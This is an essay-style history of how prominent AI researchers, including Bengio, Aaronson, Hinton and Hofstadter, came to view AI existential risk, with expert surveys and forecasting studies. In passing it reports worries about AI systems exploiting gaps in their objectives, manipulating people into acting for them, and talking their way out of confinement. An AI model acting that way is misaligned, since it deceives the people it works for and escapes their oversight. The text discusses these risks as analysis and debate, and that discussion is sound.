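Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so 92.5% of the respondents could not consider it a threat.

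Russell had answered "more than 25 years". In November, he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat to humanity. Bostrom had, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who answered his survey gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or extremely bad. They wrote that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

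They also argued that Etzioni's results were what one would expect from Bostrom's surveys. Someone who agreed with the median answers from 2013 gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. A straight line between those points gives roughly 36% by 2041, 25 years after Etzioni's survey. This person's best single answer would have been "more than 25 years", despite seeing about a one in three chance of human-level AI by then. The chance of superintelligence would be lower, but a survey that allows only one answer can't show how much lower.

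Even someone certain that superintelligence was 40 years away might have good reason to worry, depending on how bad the outcome could be, how long the safety work would take, and whether people could start it now. Dafoe and Russell gave the example of climate change, whose worst effects are also decades away. They compared the complaint that Bostrom ignored AI's benefits to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because electricity is useful.

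Their other historical example is weaker. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The example shows that experts can be wrong in this way, but it doesn't show how often they are, and technologies that experts correctly dismissed tend to be forgotten. Their own figures have limits too. "Bad on balance" covers many outcomes besides extinction, so Bostrom's survey didn't show that most experts feared the end of humanity.

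The magazine printed Etzioni's response underneath. He apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He was delighted that they agreed that AI risk should be judged from data. He did not defend his use of the 25-year horizon or explain how a question about dates could measure beliefs about danger, and he left the remaining disagreements for time to settle.

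### What Russell's position added

Dafoe and Russell's reply was the clearest success of these exchanges because it led Etzioni to apologize in public, though he apologized for an insult and did not withdraw his argument. It is hard to tell how much Russell's status contributed. He had taken part in the survey, which made the misinterpretation easy to demonstrate, and he was writing in the magazine that had published Etzioni's article.

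Russell had access that MIRI lacked. His comments appeared on Edge alongside Pinker's and Brooks's, while MIRI replied on its own blog. MIRI later added a note to its reply saying that Russell's comments echoed some of its points. CIO's report on the Washington debate, which came from *Computerworld*, quoted Russell several times but did not mention Soares. Pinker later discussed the threat from AI with Russell on a Future of Life Institute podcast.

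He also put the argument in terms AI researchers already used. Anyone who had worked on optimization would know that a program can exploit whatever its objective leaves out, so they could see the problem without first accepting any claims about superintelligence. MIRI made the same point with its digits-of-pi example, but that sounded much more like science fiction.

The endorsement may have mattered more than the wording to people outside the field. Holden Karnofsky had counted Russell's agreement with Bostrom as evidence that experts had no hidden rebuttal. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* important partly because it proved that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about.

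In September 2016, the first major report from Horvitz's One Hundred Year Study on AI, whose authors were mostly AI researchers, dismissed the idea of superhuman robots as something from the movies. Russell was surprised that people who had spent their careers trying to build intelligent machines would now claim it was impossible.

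## Which critics changed their minds later, and what do they credit?

Some of the best-known people who dismissed AI risk before 2017 now warn about it, while others are as unworried as before. Holden Karnofsky had changed his mind by 2016, and Robin Hanson never did. The table covers seven more skeptics who had at least some contact with the risk organizations or their ideas.

| Person | Contact before 2017 | View then | Latest view | Reason given |
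|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | Recorded a conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009 | Worrying was premature | 2025: governments should be more cautious, but doom is far from certain | GPT-3 and later systems; a former student's research |
| Douglas Hofstadter | Spoke at the 2006 Singularity Summit | Human-level AI was hundreds of years away | 2025: "very frightened" | The speed of progress |
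| Yoshua Bengio | Signed FLI's 2015 open letter | Human-level AI was decades or centuries away | 2026: even a 1% chance of disaster is unacceptable, but there may be a technical solution | ChatGPT; love of his family |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Talked to Bostrom at a meeting in 2015 | No superintelligence before 2070 | 2026: extinction is a real possibility | The reasoning abilities of new systems |
| Yann LeCun | Signed FLI's 2015 open letter | AI would have no drive to harm people | 2026: still an optimist | Researchers understand their models well |
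| Rodney Brooks | Spoke at the 2007 Singularity Summit | Dangerous AI was centuries away | 2025: still expects very slow progress | Machines find ordinary understanding very hard |
| Andrew Ng | Discussed AI safety on a panel in 2015 | It was too early to worry | 2023: AI should develop faster | AI will help people survive other dangers |

Most of these contacts were minor. Someone can sign a letter or give a talk without answering the argument. Seven famous people are also a poor sample, because reporters are more interested in a pioneer who regrets his work than in one who doesn't.

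### Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher in Montreal, shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. He described his change of mind in a 2023 essay and again in an April 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Bengio said in the interview that he had been exposed to worries about losing control of AI for more than a decade, partly through his student David Krueger. He also read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. Bengio writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood Russell's case intellectually but did not take in what it meant for his own career.

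Bengio carried on because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He assumed that such distant AI would work quite differently, so nobody could design safety measures for it yet. Ng and Pei Wang had said much the same. He also expected AI to bring society great benefits well before it became dangerous.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He had thought that AI still lacked "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning, and had spent more than two years on his own method for closing that gap. A few months later, GPT-4 was visibly better at this kind of reasoning. He suspected that OpenAI had achieved this mainly with more computing power and data, not a new design. He cut his estimate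 for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Nearly all his earlier reassurance had depended on the old estimate. If human-level AI might arrive within years, people would have much less time to enjoy the benefits first. And if it might come from roughly the current methods, researchers had no reason to wait for an unknown design before working on safety.

Other people's arguments seem to have mattered more to Bengio after that. He credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023 with explaining why human-level AI would soon be superhuman. People can pass on only about 39 bits a second by speaking, while computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. Bengio read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also talked to people who thought everything would be fine, hoping they would reassure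 him, but they didn't.

Bengio gives much of the credit to emotion. He says he had looked away from the risks because he was working on making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. He thinks reason alone is usually too weak to overcome such a feeling, and that it takes another feeling to do so. For him it was love for his children and his grandson, who was 20 months old when he wrote the essay.

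Whether love for his children changed Bengio's mind is impossible to check, and plenty of researchers who love their children were not alarmed by ChatGPT. The timing is better evidence, and it suggests that the new systems changed his mind. He had understood Russell's argument since 2019 without changing course, then changed course within months of seeing them. Still, the argument probably affected how he interpreted them. Many people thought ChatGPT was simply good news, but Bengio already knew a detailed case for thinking it might not be.

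His views have continued to change. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. He had been working on "Scientist AI", a design that would train AI to judge what is probably true instead of imitating or pleasing people. By April, according to Rob Wiblin's summary of their interview, he thought people using AI to seize power might be an even more likely catastrophe than accidental loss of control. Bill Hibbard had made a similar point to Luke Muehlhauser in 2012.

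Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, receives money from FLI and from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. This gives him some stake in the subject now, but LawZero started about two years after he changed his mind.

### Aaronson

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had much more direct contact with Yudkowsky. Aaronson had known of him since about 2005, and in 2008 wrote a blog post called "The Singularity Is Far". The following year the two recorded a conversation for Bloggingheads.tv, where John Horgan had interviewed Yudkowsky.

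Some viewers disliked Yudkowsky, and one complained about his pushy, condescending manner in the comments on Aaronson's *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Aaronson replied that it had sometimes bothered him too, but that he wouldn't ignore what somebody said just because the speaker reminded him of "a snotty, know-it-all little kid", since people had often used that argument against him. He thought Yudkowsky's obsession would make sense for someone who believed that the singularity was near and that people could predictably influence it. Yudkowsky's manner didn't drive Aaronson away, though Jonah Sinick was probably right that it had that effect on others.

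Aaronson's main objection was practical. Even if AI was a huge danger, he didn't see what he could do about it at the time. He thought people knew so little about a future superintelligence that anything they did would probably be useless or make matters worse.

In June 2022 he announced that he was taking a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Readers of his blog had asked what it would take for him to work on it. He treated the question as an amusing hypothetical and answered that he would need a technical problem he might be able to solve. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

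In *OpenAI!*, Aaronson partly credited Paul Christiano, a former student he considered one of the best undergraduates he had worked with at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Christiano had brought ideas from complexity theory, Aaronson's own field, into AI safety. Complexity theorists study, among other things, how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with far more. This resembles the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors. One proposal was to have two AI systems debate while a person judges.

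Aaronson gave more credit to two OpenAI systems, the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. They made worrying about AGI seem more like prudence than science fiction, and researchers could finally test their intuitions on real systems.

Christiano's role is the best evidence in any of these cases that early work had a slow effect. Christiano, a mathematician, was one of the four people at MIRI's first research workshop in November 2012. MIRI hadn't persuaded Aaronson to work on the problem, but Christiano later turned it into questions that Aaronson knew how to study. MIRI may not deserve much of the credit, because Christiano was already interested before the workshop.

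Some critics accused Aaronson of waiting until the subject was respectable, and he admitted it. He said he could think of almost no research programs that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream scientists. If he had tried harder to get the right answer early, he might also have had to take many dubious worries seriously. He acknowledged that he might be making excuses. Waiting is a reasonable policy for one busy scientist, but if every capable scientist waits, none of them will investigate an unpopular warning until the evidence is obvious.

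Aaronson has never accepted all of Yudkowsky's view. In *Reform AI Alignment*, he compared the field to a religion with an "Orthodox" branch, led by Yudkowsky and MIRI, and a "Reform" branch that included many of the safety researchers in universities and companies. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he considered whether he was just afraid to endorse something that sounded weird. He thought not, because he had published other opinions far more likely to get him into trouble.

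In 2025 Aaronson read a draft of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a post with the same title, he still doubted that an AI's goals would be independent of its abilities in the way that mattered. He also suspected that practical obstacles would slow an AI that tried to cover the earth with self-replicating machines within days. But he thought someone who agreed with only a quarter of the book should want governments to be more cautious. He regretted having needed "empirical reality" to change his mind.

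In the comments, Aaronson said he still stood by his old question about what he was supposed to do in 2008. He also said there was a case that Yudkowsky had helped start the race he was warning against, by drawing the attention of people such as Elon Musk to AGI before DeepMind or OpenAI existed. The two men are still on good enough terms for Aaronson to promote the book. Aaronson (2026) invited people in Austin to a talk by Soares that he was hosting in February.

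### Hofstadter and Hinton

Douglas Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and machines that won a Pulitzer Prize. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists him as a past speaker. *Is the singularity near?*, a 2006 blog post, says he spoke second at the first Summit and calls him "one of the less hostile skeptics".

Hofstadter said in a 2023 interview with Kim (*Doug Hofstadter*) that he had expected computers to take hundreds of years to get anywhere near the human mind. Then computers beat the world chess champion and some of the best Go players, got better at translation, and started answering difficult questions and writing poetry. He found it traumatic to watch his beliefs collapse. He hated the thought that far more intelligent systems might soon eclipse humanity, and said it was on his mind practically all the time. Language models especially surprised him because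 they pass signals through their networks in only one direction, and he had not believed that such a system could produce deep thinking.

Hofstadter's fear of AI began before ChatGPT. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a LessWrong post about the interview, reports that he had been expressing it in private since at least 2014. In public, he was still an energetic critic of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

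The Summit doesn't explain it either. Hofstadter told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that around 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?" It asked whether humanity's artificial successors would count as "us". He wrote it seven years before Yudkowsky founded the Institute. A few years later he changed the date in the title to 2093, and in 2025 he was wondering about 2033.

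Hofstadter mainly fears that AI will make people as insignificant as cockroaches. He thinks AI could conceivably destroy humanity, but he doesn't base this on the Institute's argument about badly chosen goals.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to today's AI, talked to Nick Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in 2015. According to Raffi Khatchadourian's article about Bostrom in *The New Yorker* that year, Hinton did not expect superintelligence before 2070. But he was already gloomy about AI, because he thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

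Hinton therefore changed his mind about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how it might get out of control, rather than turning from an optimist into a pessimist. In May 2023, just after he left Google, Fortune (2023) reported that he had recently revised his views about how well these systems could reason. He now worried that AI would learn to manipulate people by reading every novel and all of Machiavelli, and would then get them to do what it couldn't do itself.

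Yudkowsky had been saying for years that an AI locked in a box might talk its way out. Hinton has a similar worry, but he said the change was in his opinion of the systems. *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (Wright, 2026) describes Hinton as still somewhat hopeful, provided people take the prospect of catastrophe seriously.

### LeCun, Ng and Brooks

Yann LeCun knows as much about neural networks as Bengio and Hinton do, and has seen the same progress. Bengio mentions many debates with his friend LeCun in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, and says their views on some of these issues are still very different.

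According to Wright, LeCun has argued that researchers understand their models well enough that people needn't fear large, dark surprises. Wright objects that the recent history of AI is full of surprises. For example, language models turned out to be able to write code, and engineers set out to improve this ability only after it appeared. This is a good answer to LeCun, although a surprising ability isn't necessarily dangerous.

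LeCun and Bengio both signed FLI's letter in 2015 and attended its Asilomar conference in 2017, but only Bengio later changed his mind. This suggests that early contact followed by impressive new systems isn't enough to change a critic's mind. One likely reason LeCun didn't change his is that he has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level AI, so their progress gave him much less reason than it gave Bengio to revise his estimate of when it will arrive.

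Ng did not change his mind after ChatGPT either. In 2023 he wrote that AI would be a key part of the answer to pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that people who wanted humanity to survive should therefore speed up its development.

Rodney Brooks spoke at the Institute's second Summit, as IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* records. In 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has graded every January since. He did not expect to live to see a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does, and he still held that view in January 2025. He has been right about some things, including how slowly self-driving cars would spread. But a forecast about robots offers little reassurance about AI that works through computers and persuades people to do what it can't do itself.

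### Could the old arguments have worked slowly?

Early engagement may have made people familiar with an argument years before AI was good enough for them to take the argument seriously. Bengio's account fits this explanation well, Aaronson's fits fairly well, and Hofstadter's hardly fits.

Bengio's and Aaronson's accounts also fit a simpler explanation, that the early arguments made no difference and the new systems would have alarmed both men anyway. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984) had already shown machines turning on people before the Singularity Institute existed.

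One way to tell these explanations apart would be to compare researchers who knew the arguments before 2022 with similar colleagues who didn't. If familiarity helped, the first group should have become concerned sooner or more often, and their worries should have been more specific. Someone who had read Bostrom or Russell, for example, might ask whether an AI would protect a badly chosen goal, rather than whether it would become evil, as someone who had only seen the films might.

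Records from the time would be more reliable than memories. Bengio wrote in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, but by his own account he avoided it for most of that time. Old emails, lecture notes or reviews could show how much he had thought about it, and might show whether Krueger raised particular arguments that Bengio used later.

A harder problem is that people who were already open to the subject were more likely to read about it. FLI's 2015 grant competition could help here, because FLI turned down most applicants, and some of them must have been almost as good as the winners. Someone could compare the lowest-ranked winners with the applicants who narrowly missed. If those winners did much more safety research over the next ten years, or were more worried about AI at the end of that period, the grants and the meetings that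 came with them probably had an effect. We would still learn little about the effect of blog debates, which anyone could read.

### What researchers have told surveys

Surveys can show whether ordinary researchers changed their minds along with the famous ones. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller conducted the earliest useful survey in 2012 and 2013. They received 170 answers from four groups, including attendees of AGI conferences, who were presumably more interested in the subject than most researchers. Only 29 of the 100 most cited AI researchers replied. Oren Etzioni got a better response rate for his 2016 survey, but he asked only about dates.

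AI Impacts has since run larger surveys of people who published at leading AI conferences. It asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a more demanding definition than Bostrom and Müller's, which required only that machines do most jobs as well as a typical person. The later surveys are therefore easier to compare with each other than with the first one. "Extremely bad" in the table means an outcome such as human extinction.

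| Year | Replies | Even chance of such machines by | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

Researchers' forecasts hardly changed in six years, then became 13 years earlier between the 2022 survey, which finished before ChatGPT came out, and the 2023 survey. This fits Bengio's and Hinton's accounts. But the median researcher's estimate of the danger didn't change, so by this measure the famous researchers who changed their minds were not typical.

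The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from about half in 2016 to about 70% in 2022. ChatGPT doesn't explain this rise, because it was released later. FLI's campaign to make the subject respectable may have contributed, but so may the steady improvement in AI over those years and the problems AI was already causing.

AI Impacts didn't survey the same people each time, and most of those it contacted never replied. Many of the researchers who answered in 2023 had entered the field since 2016, so the median could have stayed steady even if individuals changed their minds in both directions. The wording also greatly affected the answers. When the 2023 survey asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, respondents put the even chance at 2116, compared with 2047 for a question that sounds nearly the same.

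### Putting skeptics and worriers together

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, has tried to create better conditions for argument than a blog or a stage allows. Its 2022 tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good records of prediction. They discussed humanity's greatest risks in stages from June to October. They had incentives to give reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, but the two groups still disagreed widely.

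In April and May 2023, the institute followed this with an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were 22 forecasters and experts, some concerned about the risk from AI over the next century and some skeptical (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Neither side moved far toward the other. GPT-4 had come out in March, so the skeptics had the same evidence that had impressed Bengio, but they remained unconvinced. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), presents the project as a test of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

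80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some of the skeptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. So part of the disagreement was about how soon AI would become dangerous, and Bengio, Hofstadter and Hinton all changed their minds about that. If timing is a skeptic's main objection, they may learn more from watching AI improve than from hearing the argument again.

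The study was small and lasted only two months. The institute also chose participants because they disagreed, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. Bengio knew the arguments for more than ten years before he acted on them, so he would have appeared unmoved in a study that short.

### Money and community

The field could also have grown without many skeptics changing their minds. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes overlapping communities interested in effective altruism and existential risk. These communities attract newcomers and produce research through web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Their members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organizations, where they influence what others think about AI.

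This fits the growth in spending after 2014, when a few donors paid for most of the new work, and it helps explain why many young researchers arrived with similar ideas. It doesn't explain Bengio's change of mind, because he already had a secure and famous career in making AI more capable. It partly explains Aaronson's. He had a permanent post and had known about the subject for 17 years, but he joined the field after a safety researcher at a company offered him a way in.

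Money also draws people away from safety research. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that safety work pays less, and that many of his students seem to agree that AI is dangerous but worry about their careers and families. Wiblin said he often suspected that people dismissed the risk because they owned shares in AI companies, but he doubted that money was the main explanation because he had noticed that many people with no such interest dismissed it too.

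Wiblin also disliked hearing that he was worried only because he had read too much science fiction, and thought such explanations seldom persuade anyone. Someone at MIRI could similarly reply to a sociologist that showing how donors and web forums spread a belief doesn't prove it false. The sociologist's account does mean that a count of safety researchers is a poor measure of how many skeptics the early organizations won over, since many of those researchers had never been skeptics.
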